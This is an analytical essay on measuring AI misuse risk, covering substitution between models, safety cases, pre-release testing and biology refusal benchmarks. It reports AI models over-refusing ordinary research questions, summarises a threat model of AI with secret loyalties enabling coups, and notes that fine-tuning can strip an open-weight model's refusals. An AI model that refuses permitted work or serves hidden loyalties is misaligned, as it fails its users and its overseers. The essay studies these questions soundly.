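In the earlier example, the model helps 5 of the 50 people who ask it each year and refuses 45. If those 45 give up on AI, the model's help adds 0.1 successes a year, or 0.02 for each person helped. If 36 of them instead get equally good help from another model, 41 people are helped and AI adds 41 × 0.02 = 0.82 successes a year, even though the first model refuses the same 45 people.

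Its developer could reply that the other model caused the increase. To test this reply, suppose that each of the 50 people, including the 5 whom the first model helped, has an 80% chance of finding equal help elsewhere.

| The first model | People with help from any AI model | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | 40 | 0.80 |
| Exists, with safeguards | 41 | 0.82 |
| Exists, without safeguards | 50 | 1.00 |

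Releasing the model without safeguards adds 0.20 successes a year, and releasing it with them adds 0.02. The safeguards therefore remove 90% of the harm this model adds, but only 18% of the harm people do with AI help of any kind. A developer can use the first percentage to decide whether its release would make things worse, while a government that wants to know how much danger the public faces needs the second.

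The 80% figure is invented, and the result depends on it. Some people will give up after one refusal, and others will find only a weaker model. If the other model gave half the benefit, the 36 people who switched would add 0.36 successes a year instead of 0.72.

The effect of refusals also depends on how soon other models can give equal help. Suppose none can for the first six months after release. The safeguarded model then allows 0.05 extra successes in the first half of the year and 0.41 in the second, a total of 0.46, compared with 1.00 if it had no safeguards. The refusals prevent 0.54 successes in the first year but only 0.18 in each later year, so on these assumptions their main effect is to delay misuse.

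How much time safeguards buy depends especially on how far open-weight models lag behind, because users can remove the safeguards from those models. Amodei's reply gives a rough minimum for the lag behind the strongest models. He says Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026, did not make them generally available until June, and probably sacrificed a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. If Anthropic was several months ahead of every rival, it was at least that far ahead of open-weight developers. But this is a company's estimate of its own lead, and it concerns general ability. For misuse, the relevant lag is the time until an open-weight model gives equal help with a particular harmful task, which is zero for tasks that open-weight models already do well.

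Substitution also makes misuse harder to detect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to favour open-weight models if these keep pace with closed ones, which would hide some of the attackers' activity from developers. A developer might then record fewer harmful requests and mistake the drop for success.

### People with privileged access

Refusal tests usually measure what the public can get from a model. People with privileged access can use a version with fewer safeguards, and they may be able to do much more harm than an ordinary user.

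Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take this concern furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which considers future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. According to Forethought's summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to use such systems to seize power, and this could happen even in established democracies.

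Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. An AI workforce loyal only to one leader could do their work without providing that check on power. Davidson and colleagues also warn of AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and of a few people gaining exclusive access to the capabilities a coup would need. Such access could come from one AI project pulling ahead of the others, or from a few people gaining control inside a leading project.

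In the formula's terms, N is tiny, S is enormous, and b may be close to 1 no matter how often the public version refuses. This argument identifies a group of potential misusers whom tests of a public service would miss. It is a forecast about systems more capable than today's, so it cannot show that privileged access already causes more harm than public access.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, shows what limits a powerful customer faces in practice. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department had used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, since March 2025. The public version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor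 that recorded risk scores but could not stop requests, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used the model.

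In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Department objected to a supplier limiting lawful operations. At a later hearing, a government lawyer said the military feared Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

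When the talks failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a company's products from its contracts. Two courts reached different conclusions under different statutes. In August a California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation made under the other statute. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during active operations, partly because it had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

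Those refusals appear to be the ones the California court describes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the agency to enable appropriate use. This is a small example of the missing context Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since a request that looks suspicious from an anonymous user may be routine at a public health agency.

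The Department has since stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

None of this is evidence that the Department planned to misuse AI. It asked for lawful uses, and people disagree about whether some of those would be harmful. Claude Gov may also still have refused some requests. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court thought Claude's training alone could constrain the Department's operations. But a refusal test on the public version would have provided no information about the two limits in dispute, because they were terms of a contract.

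Governments can also substitute one vendor for another. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The appeals court's decision may also change what those vendors offer. If a court can treat a model's past refusals as evidence that its developer is a security risk, companies that want government contracts have a reason to build models that refuse less.

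### Is "structural" only a label?

A sceptic could object that "structural" is just a name for whatever the tests leave out. Someone who takes a refused request to another model is misusing that model, and so is an official who uses AI to seize power. On this view, evaluators need to test more models and versions, and the "structural" category adds nothing.

The objection is right that both cases involve misuse, but misuse can still have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of whether one agent behaving better would reduce the danger helps to find them. In the substitution example, suppose the first developer improves until its model refuses all 50 people. Forty of them still find help elsewhere, and the extra successes fall only from 0.82 to 0.80 a year. The danger hardly depends on that developer's conduct, so substitution still counts as a structural cause. The danger would shrink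 if all developers with equally capable models improved together, but no single company's refusal test can show whether that is happening.

Privileged access to frontier models is only partly a structural risk. A coup requires a leader willing to attempt one, so the danger depends heavily on who that leader is. The structural part is the arrangement that gives a few people exclusive access and lets them act without anyone else's cooperation, because it would still be there for the next leader. Some of the remaining problem is a gap in testing. Evaluators could run refusal tests on the versions that staff and governments use if someone with authority over those versions let them.

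### Ordinary requests in large numbers

Harm can also build up from requests that are unremarkable on their own. A refusal test scores one request or conversation at a time, but a fraudster cares about the return from a whole campaign.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an analysis by METR in which AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could complete. Suppose a scam brings in an average of $1 per person targeted but needs $3 of labour to research and write to each one, so nobody would run it. At a thirtieth of the labour cost, the same scam costs 10 cents per target and makes a profit of 90 cents, or $90,000 from 100,000 people. It becomes profitable without any single message being more persuasive, and each message might be one that the model ought to write for an honest customer.

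The phishing figures are a reason for caution, because cheap text makes little difference when other steps hold an operation back. If writing accounts for a tenth of the cost of a campaign, free writing can cut the total by at most a tenth. The argument becomes stronger as models take over more steps. A model that can carry out a whole attack removes several bottlenecks, although its operator may still need money, infrastructure and a way to collect the proceeds.

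The sceptic's objection partly answers the argument about scale, because evaluators could score an entire simulated campaign instead of separate requests. Developers can also look for patterns across an account. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than judging each request as it arrives, since an account may contain hundreds of queries and analysts can take their time. Neither measure addresses the change in incentives, which is structural. When an unprofitable crime becomes profitable, N rises because more people have a reason to attempt it, and stopping one of them leaves the opportunity open to others.

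### How fast defenders respond

How much damage a capability can do depends on the defences it meets. Suppose a model helps attackers turn a newly discovered software flaw into a working attack within 10 days. If the owners of the affected systems take 30 days to install a fix, they are exposed for 20 days. If they take 12 days, they are exposed for 2. The model's capability score and refusal rate are the same in both cases, but the exposure lasts ten times longer in the first.

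Anthropic tried to use this mechanism with its Mythos-class models, which it offered only to a limited set of partners between February and June 2026 so that they could work on cyber defence. Amodei says many companies secured their systems in that time, before models with such abilities became widely available. He was defending his company's record, and he gives no count of the systems secured or the attacks prevented. The reasoning is still sound, because the model can no longer help anyone exploit flaws that defenders fix before the general release.

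The plan relied on privileged access, which is a danger according to the argument about coups. Giving a few organisations early access to a powerful model helps if they use the time to repair systems, but does harm if they use it to attack or dominate others. Refusals also played a part, since Amodei says the general release came when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. The case for defence is therefore compatible with safeguards, which can give defenders the time they need.

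This mechanism withstands the sceptic's objection most clearly of the four. The attacker, the model and its answers can all stay the same while the harm rises or falls with how quickly people respond to the attack, so no additional test of the model's answers would detect the difference.

If the Anti-Phishing Working Group was right that phishing fell because the free domain-name service closed, the closure suggests how much a change outside AI can achieve. Such defences can also be worth having for other reasons. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mentions better building ventilation and pandemic preparation, which existing viruses already justify and which would also limit the harm from an engineered one.

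But these defences take money and effort, most of which comes from people other than the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a great burden on the rest of society, which has to learn, for example, that a realistic video no longer proves anything. They think developers should bear some of that burden because they profit from the beneficial uses of AI, but they know of no legal tool that would make developers do so.

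## The case for keeping refusal and uplift tests

Defenders of refusal tests and uplift trials argue that they help a developer decide whether to release a finished model, to whom, and with which safeguards. That decision requires evidence that is available before release, is specific to the model, and points to something the developer can change. Crime statistics arrive too late, and a study of how quickly hospitals respond to an outbreak would produce the same results whichever model was about to be released. Refusal tests and uplift trials meet all three conditions. The developer can retrain the model or add a block if the refusal rate is too low, and can restrict access or hold the model back if the uplift is too high.

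OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), testers received several versions of the model on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its public release. Some had full production safeguards, one lacked the separate biological classifiers, and one had no biological safeguards. Unlike earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way, the version without classifiers rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

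The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so the fault would have affected the public only if the classifiers had failed. But testing revealed it before release, located it in one layer of one model, and led to a repair within three weeks. Better estimates of N, a or S could not have done that. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes the same role in general terms, with evaluations before release informing both the conditions of release and the design of safeguards.

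### Two factors that multiply

In the formula for extra harm, a model's safeguards mainly affect b, the chance that someone who asks for help gets it, and its abilities mainly affect p1 − p0, the gain from that help. Because the terms multiply, a low value of either limits the harm that comes through this model, and a value of zero would eliminate it however many people tried. In the first worked example, the model added 0.1 successes a year. Cutting either b from 0.1 to 0.01 or the gain from 2 percentage points to 0.2 would reduce that to 0.01.

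A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes inability safety cases, based on the model not being capable enough to be dangerous, from control safety cases, based on mitigations. OpenAI can no longer make an inability case for Astra in cybersecurity because the model has met the company's Critical threshold.

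No test can show that either factor is exactly zero, and how low it needs to be depends on N and S. A control safety case therefore has to reintroduce those terms.

### From testers' time to a yearly risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, show how a developer could argue that safeguards keep the expected harm added by an otherwise dangerous model below a threshold, T. They focus on novices with less than $30,000 and count an attempt only if someone spends more than two weeks on it.

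The developer first asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need. Testers then try to get useful answers from the safeguarded model. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's answer). The result for each tester is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Account bans would interrupt the work, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds a time penalty whenever a ban would have applied. A separate group of testers helps estimate the size of that penalty.

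Several choices make the estimate cautious. The testers are more skilled than the novices, earn more when they succeed, hold no shares in the company, and may start with the easiest requests, so a novice should need longer than they do.

The developer then converts time into risk. With N for the number of attempts a year and S for the harm each success causes, as before:

yearly risk = N × S × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

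Here p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Specialists estimate N, S, f(t) and the chance of success without the model. They use capability tests to estimate the chance of success with a model without safeguards.

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose a person makes Q requests a month, so that r requests take r/Q months with the unsafeguarded model. If getting past the safeguards for those r requests takes E(r) extra months, which the developer estimates from the testers' curves, then

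p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

The person reaches the same chance of success, but later. Safeguards reduce the risk because some people give up before then.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people try each year and getting past the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, so each attempt takes twice as long.

| Time a person will spend | People | Chance of success without the model | With the unsafeguarded model | With the safeguarded model |
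|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 6 months | 20 | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10 | 3% | 8% | 4% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.5** | **2.3** | **0.8** |

Someone who spends 12 months with the safeguarded model gets as far as someone who spends 6 months with the unsafeguarded one, so both have a 4% chance. The unsafeguarded model adds 2.3 − 0.5 = 1.8 successes a year, and the safeguarded model adds 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the first adds $1.8 billion a year and the second $300 million. With T at $500 million, the developer could release only the safeguarded version. (The paper's formula for the risk without the model uses the curve for the unsafeguarded model. This must be a misprint, because safeguards would then seem to push the risk below its starting level.)

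This calculation does not include the refusal rate on plain requests. A model could refuse 99% of them and still do badly if testers needed only an afternoon to get past its safeguards. The safety case therefore supports adversarial tests more strongly than simple refusal tests, which are mainly useful as a quick first check.

### How to set the threshold

Clymer and colleagues leave the value of T to the developer, who is supposed to attach numbers to the risk levels in its own safety framework, such as "high". The aim is for the safeguarded model to pose no more risk than a less capable model would without safeguards. Setting these numbers makes the developer state how much harm it will accept. Stelling and colleagues found that most company frameworks do not state this.

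In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) instead base their limit on California's SB-53, which counts more than $1 billion of damage from one incident as catastrophic. They use that sum as a rough limit on the extra harm a model adds in a year. They estimate that the most capable models, offered to the public through an ordinary interface, could add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. To keep that harm under $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure, which roughly combines a and b, to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

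That target is illustrative. Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs themselves, and all the dollar figures scale with their estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. The cost could plausibly be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the target anywhere from about 7% down to about 0.7%. A safeguard that cut exposure to 5% would meet the target if the cost were $100 billion, but would leave exposure nearly seven times too high if it were $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues also stress that their calculation does not show that any existing safeguards reach the target. To check that, an auditor would need data such as how often identity checks accept the wrong person and how often monitoring fails.

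The law's figure is also for a single incident, whereas their figure is the total for a year's attacks, most of them small. The benchmark is a convenient round number for discussion, and a government would still have to decide what yearly total to tolerate.

### After release, and the limits of the calculation

The safety case continues after release, when far more people start looking for weaknesses. The developer keeps testing and promises to act within a month if the estimated risk approaches T, restricting access when necessary. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all safeguards to see whether a month is fast enough. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices' attempts are slow. They call the one-month limit arbitrary. A danger someone could cause in a few days would need a much faster response.

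They also call their uplift calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It assumes that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and it works poorly when a few answers could do serious harm. In my example, doubling S to $2 billion would raise the safeguarded model's extra harm from $300 million to $600 million, above the threshold, without changing any test result. The structural terms that critics emphasise can therefore determine whether the extra harm exceeds the threshold, and here they rest on specialists' judgement.

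But this is also the safety case's main advantage over a table of refusal rates. Anyone who thinks the developer has underestimated S can change it and see whether the conclusion still holds. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says the purpose is to make transparent decisions about release and access possible. The same equation can account for better defences, which lower S or the chance that an attempt succeeds. The risk a release adds also depends on other developers' models. Stelling and colleagues quote Google's framework, which says that a release is less likely to add much risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards.

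### Results with and without safeguards

Most developers do not publish a calculation like this. In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues proposed a simpler method. They suggested reporting how capable a model is without its safeguards and how often it complies with dangerous requests with them on, then using the two results to place the model in a grid.

| | Rarely complies with dangerous requests | Often complies |
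|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capabilities** | Probably safe to release, even as an open-weight model | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before the next model |
| **Dangerous capabilities** | May be safe behind a controlled interface, if the developer protects the parameters from theft | Not ready for any release without stronger safeguards |

Bowen and colleagues applied the grid to four models. They had no access to unsafeguarded versions, so they estimated capability with WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry that models almost never refuse. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and recorded how often each model complied. Their summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, sets the thresholds at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance and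 calls both "arbitrary benchmarks" because neither comes from a formal risk assessment.

A capability test alone would not have distinguished GPT-4o from OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o scored between 70% and 75% on the chemistry questions, above the 60% threshold for dangerous capabilities, and o1 had similar accuracy. But GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the dangerous requests, well above the 20% threshold, while o1 complied with no more than about 15%. GPT-4o therefore falls in the bottom right of the grid, where OpenAI would need stronger safeguards before any release. The o1 model falls in the bottom left and could be released behind a controlled interface.

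If the accuracy line were moved from 60% to 80%, GPT-4o would count as not dangerous and move to the top right of the grid, where it may be safe to release. Its 50% compliance rate would then be a warning about OpenAI's next model. The grid's value as a release rule therefore depends on the reasons for placing its lines where they are, and 60% on a multiple-choice exam does not correspond to any known amount of uplift.

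The sample is also small. If the 39 requests were a random sample, o1's compliance rate of 15% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so its true rate might be above the 20% line. GPT-4o's result is far enough above the line that the margin of error doesn't matter.

A further experiment shows why both results belong in the grid. Bowen and colleagues made a helpful-only version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. Its refusal rate on the 39 requests fell from 80% to 8%, while its accuracy on the chemistry questions only fell from 54% to 52%. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same, which moves the model from the left column to the right but leaves it in the same row.

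Some people object that one good safety case is enough, so a developer needs to show either that the model can't help with misuse or that its safeguards hold, but not both. Bowen and colleagues reply that a developer also has to plan for its next model and for safeguard failures. The reply seems right about capable models, because testing a model without safeguards shows how much harm could follow if someone stole its parameters. For a plainly weak model, the refusal test adds little to the decision about the current release, though it takes few resources to run.

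Outside testers seldom had access to unsafeguarded versions of models when Bowen and colleagues made their proposal, but SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that this has begun to change. SecureBio found the model highly capable, which suggests it belongs in the bottom row, and the low break rates in Gray Swan's tests suggest the left column. However, those rates come from deliberate attacks, so they don't directly measure how often the model complies with plain requests.

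### What a failed test shows, and what a passed one doesn't

A developer learns more when a model fails a refusal test than when it passes. A single harmful answer proves that the model's safeguards have a gap, but a model that refuses every request in the test may still answer a different harmful one.

If a model refuses all 39 requests on a test, its true compliance rate on requests of that kind could still be about 7%. A longer test would narrow the range of plausible rates, but only for similar requests.

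Capability tests have the same asymmetry. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network even once, within a fixed computing budget and a number of runs set in advance. No model released before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. One success shows that a model can complete the attack. But a model with GPT-5.5's apparent success rate of 20% would fail all ten runs about one time in nine, so ten failures are weak evidence of inability. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list models with no successes in ten runs as having less than a 5% chance of success, which the runs alone cannot support.

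The standard of proof matters a great deal in uplift trials. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), developers' frameworks largely require a study to use non-experts, to cover reliable production and deployment of a weapon, and to show expert-level instruction with an uplift that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Requiring significance makes a small trial easier for a model to pass. Suppose 2 of 25 people succeed at a stand-in task without the model and 5 of 25 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 8% to 20%, but the difference is far from significant. A developer could truthfully report that the trial found no significant uplift, although the result is compatible with a large one. A more cautious rule would require the trial to rule out an unacceptable uplift.

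A failed refusal test is also limited evidence, because it shows a fault only in what the evaluators tested. That may be just one layer of the service, as with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Evaluators can also credit the wrong safeguard. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examined biology assistants that combined a provider's model with downstream safeguards. Two setups seemed good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When the study separated the layers, the provider's own block accounted for 55.3 points of this selectivity, while the two added safeguards contributed −4.3 and 0 points. An evaluator who credited the added safeguards would expect them to protect a different model, but the result doesn't support that. The study concludes that evaluators should test the complete route through which users get access. SecureBio tests the full service and also tests its layers separately, which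 gives a developer more to act on.

### The critics' answer and the defenders' reply

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object to how people use the tests. Companies put effort into improving numbers they can measure, and some of that effort may belong elsewhere. On Anterola and colleagues' figures, if better defences blocked 75% of the extra harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion a year without any change in a refusal rate. A developer whose public reputation depends on refusal scores has little reason to pay for those defences.

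Passing scores also reach more readers than their caveats do. Bowen and colleagues found that Google's report on Gemini 1.5 said the model refused more often than earlier models but gave no refusal rates and no results for a version without safeguards. A reader could easily take the claim about refusals as evidence of safety. Anthropic made a similar criticism of the whole field in November 2026. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the reporter Caroline Ryan reports that the company admits that when it calls a new model safer than the last one, it only means that the model scored higher on tests somebody designed. Anthropic's example is a model that refuses every question about suicide, which would do well on a refusal test but would not help the people who need it.

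Defenders can reply that these are arguments for reporting the tests better. A result is harder to misquote if it is published with the version tested, the over-refusal rate and a capability score. If a developer dropped the tests, a fault like the one in GPT-6.2 Astra would probably go unnoticed until the classifiers failed. Anterola and colleagues' figures also support this reply. The improved defences still leave $30.7 billion of extra harm, so safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 3% of the public level to bring the total under $1 billion.

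Forecasts point the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 specialists' estimates of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% as a baseline. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if developers also protected their models and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The two measures together remove about nine-tenths of the increase, but the combined estimate doesn't show how much each contributes, and developers largely control only the first. The estimate is also a judgement about a hypothetical situation, and most of the group expected AI to take until after 2030 to match top virologists on the Virology Capabilities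 Test. A model had done so by April 2025.

Defenders of refusal tests are less convincing when they reply to the concern that the tests take effort away from other protections. Within a company the tests probably displace little, because money a developer saves on them would not automatically go to hospitals or network security. But a regulator's staff who spend a year checking refusal scores are not checking how quickly water companies fix their software, however good the tests are.

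## Does a higher refusal rate mean less harmful help?

A higher refusal rate may mean that a model gives less harmful help, that it turns away more biologists with ordinary questions, or that its provider has tightened a filter since the last test. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading AI safety evaluations as scientists read each other's experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support. Three biology benchmarks from 2026 help answer both questions for refusal tests, because each covers legitimate requests as well as risky ones.

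### The same task at three levels of risk

*RefusalBench*, from May 2026, uses 141 prompts about designing proteins on a computer. They come in 47 sets of three, with the same task but a different protein in each prompt. In one set, the user wants a molecule that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or to a bacterial toxin on a US control list. The researchers call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use. Because the task stays the same within a set, differences in refusals should reflect how risky the protein looks.

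The researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models, with the same short instruction to act as a helpful biology research assistant. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows seven of the models and includes their results on the separate control set of 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse.

| Model | All 141 prompts | Benign | Dual-use | Dual-use minus benign (points) | Control set |
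|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.3% |

Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on benign ones, measures how well a model separates the two. A model that refuses both equally often scores zero. Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model but barely distinguished dual-use requests from benign ones, while Grok 4.20 distinguished them best despite ranking seventh in overall refusals. This is the main reason *RefusalBench* concludes that refusal rates misrank models.

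Claude Opus 4.7's overall refusal rate was 16 points higher than Opus 4.6's, but this didn't reduce help with dual-use prompts, the riskiest level, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, of which 21 were benign and two were borderline.

Youden's J has its own weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. Those prompts describe plausible research, and the control prompts differ from them in giving no legitimate purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of the control prompts and only 17% of the dual-use ones. That counts as poor discrimination under J, but a university laboratory might want this behaviour. The ranking therefore depends on a decision about who should get help with dual-use work.

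A model's provider predicted refusals much better than the provider's region did. After adjusting for task and risk level, *RefusalBench* found that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, with a plausible range of about 6 to 78. At that ratio, if another company's model refused 10% of a set of requests, an Anthropic model would refuse about 70%. The researchers found no effect of region, but they tested only one European model and six Asian ones, so they could easily have missed an effect.

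The researchers attribute the provider effect to the route users take to reach the model. About 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals fell under one reason, safety policy, which suggests a filter that returns stock replies. Consistent with this, when the researchers reworded the opening instruction and re-ran 36 prompts, refusal rates moved by at most 6.7 points for two Claude models but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. A refusal rate for one of those three therefore applies to the model under a particular instruction, and a customer who writes a different instruction may see very different behaviour.

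### Broader questions and hidden hazards

*BioTIER*, from July 2026, covers biology more widely. It includes 398 hazardous prompts, whose answers Marshall and colleagues want models to withhold from the general public. Of these, 249 are about the few topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the rest are about dual-use research. It also includes harmless prompts, some of which are close to the boundary between safe and hazardous. The 52 models tested refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the hazardous prompts.

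Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused more harmless questions than any other model. It answered only 76.3% of them, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes were concentrated among safe questions about risky subjects. Claude models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Refusing a conceptual question probably prevents less harm than refusing to provide a working protocol, but both raise the refusal rate by the same amount.

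An average refusal rate can also hide a gap in a single subject. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one catastrophic theme, which Marshall and colleagues do not name. Even for the four strictest models, that theme accounted for more than two-fifths of the prompts they wrongly answered. A refusal rate of 96% offers almost no protection against someone asking about that theme.

Kimi K2.6 refused far more often on *RefusalBench* than on *BioTIER*. It had the highest refusal rate of any model in *RefusalBench*, where it refused 91.5% of the benign prompts. On *BioTIER*, it refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts and answered about 98% or more of the harmless ones. The prompts cover different subjects, and the evaluators may have accessed the model through different services. Still, either score alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how the model behaves in general.

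A strict model's refusal rate also doesn't measure how much help is available from AI as a whole. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Since *BioTIER* doesn't score accuracy, the count shows only how easily someone can find a model that will reply.

In most of these prompts, the wording gives the model some sign of the risk. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin et al., 2026) tests how models respond when the wording suggests more or less risk than the task carries. Fourteen experts wrote 46 "Red-Team" tasks that read like normal research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. In one, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence shows that it is toxic. The experts also adapted 61 "Routine" tasks from published research, and many of these tasks use alarming vocabulary.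 One asks for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as a scientist developing an antivenom might.

Wintermute and colleagues ran ten models in 16 combinations with software that let the models open files and use tools. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

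The two refusal rates rose together, with a correlation of 0.91. Six of the ten models appear twice, so the 16 combinations are not all independent. But the pattern supports Wintermute and colleagues' explanation that words in the request trigger most refusals. Provider filters caused most of these refusals. For GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%.

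A filter that reacts to words can raise a refusal rate without detecting more concealed hazards. A model allowed to reason about the biology might detect more of them. When Wintermute and colleagues asked models to judge whether each task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused about 15% to 20% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when asked to do the tasks. This is weak evidence of an improvement because the filters left few cases for the models to decide.

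These results should not count too heavily against refusal tests. A person who can hide a dangerous sequence inside a plausible research task already has some expertise, while a novice may ask openly. Wintermute and colleagues also do not treat every refusal of routine work as a mistake, since some of that work has dual uses and developers can reasonably differ in how strict to be.

### Scores that move after release

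System cards describe a model's safeguards around the time of its launch, but developers keep adjusting those safeguards afterward. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports on regular testing since October.

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
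| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 46% → 74% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67% → 52% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80% → 68% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 95% → 95% | Changed by about 2 points or less |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% → about 80% | Rose slightly |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Stayed near 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |

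The change in Claude Opus 5.5 took one week and amounts to about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts. SecureBio traces both this change and the fall in Grok 4.7's refusals to system-level blocks. Anthropic had said in its November system card it was continuing to reduce false alarms from its classifiers.

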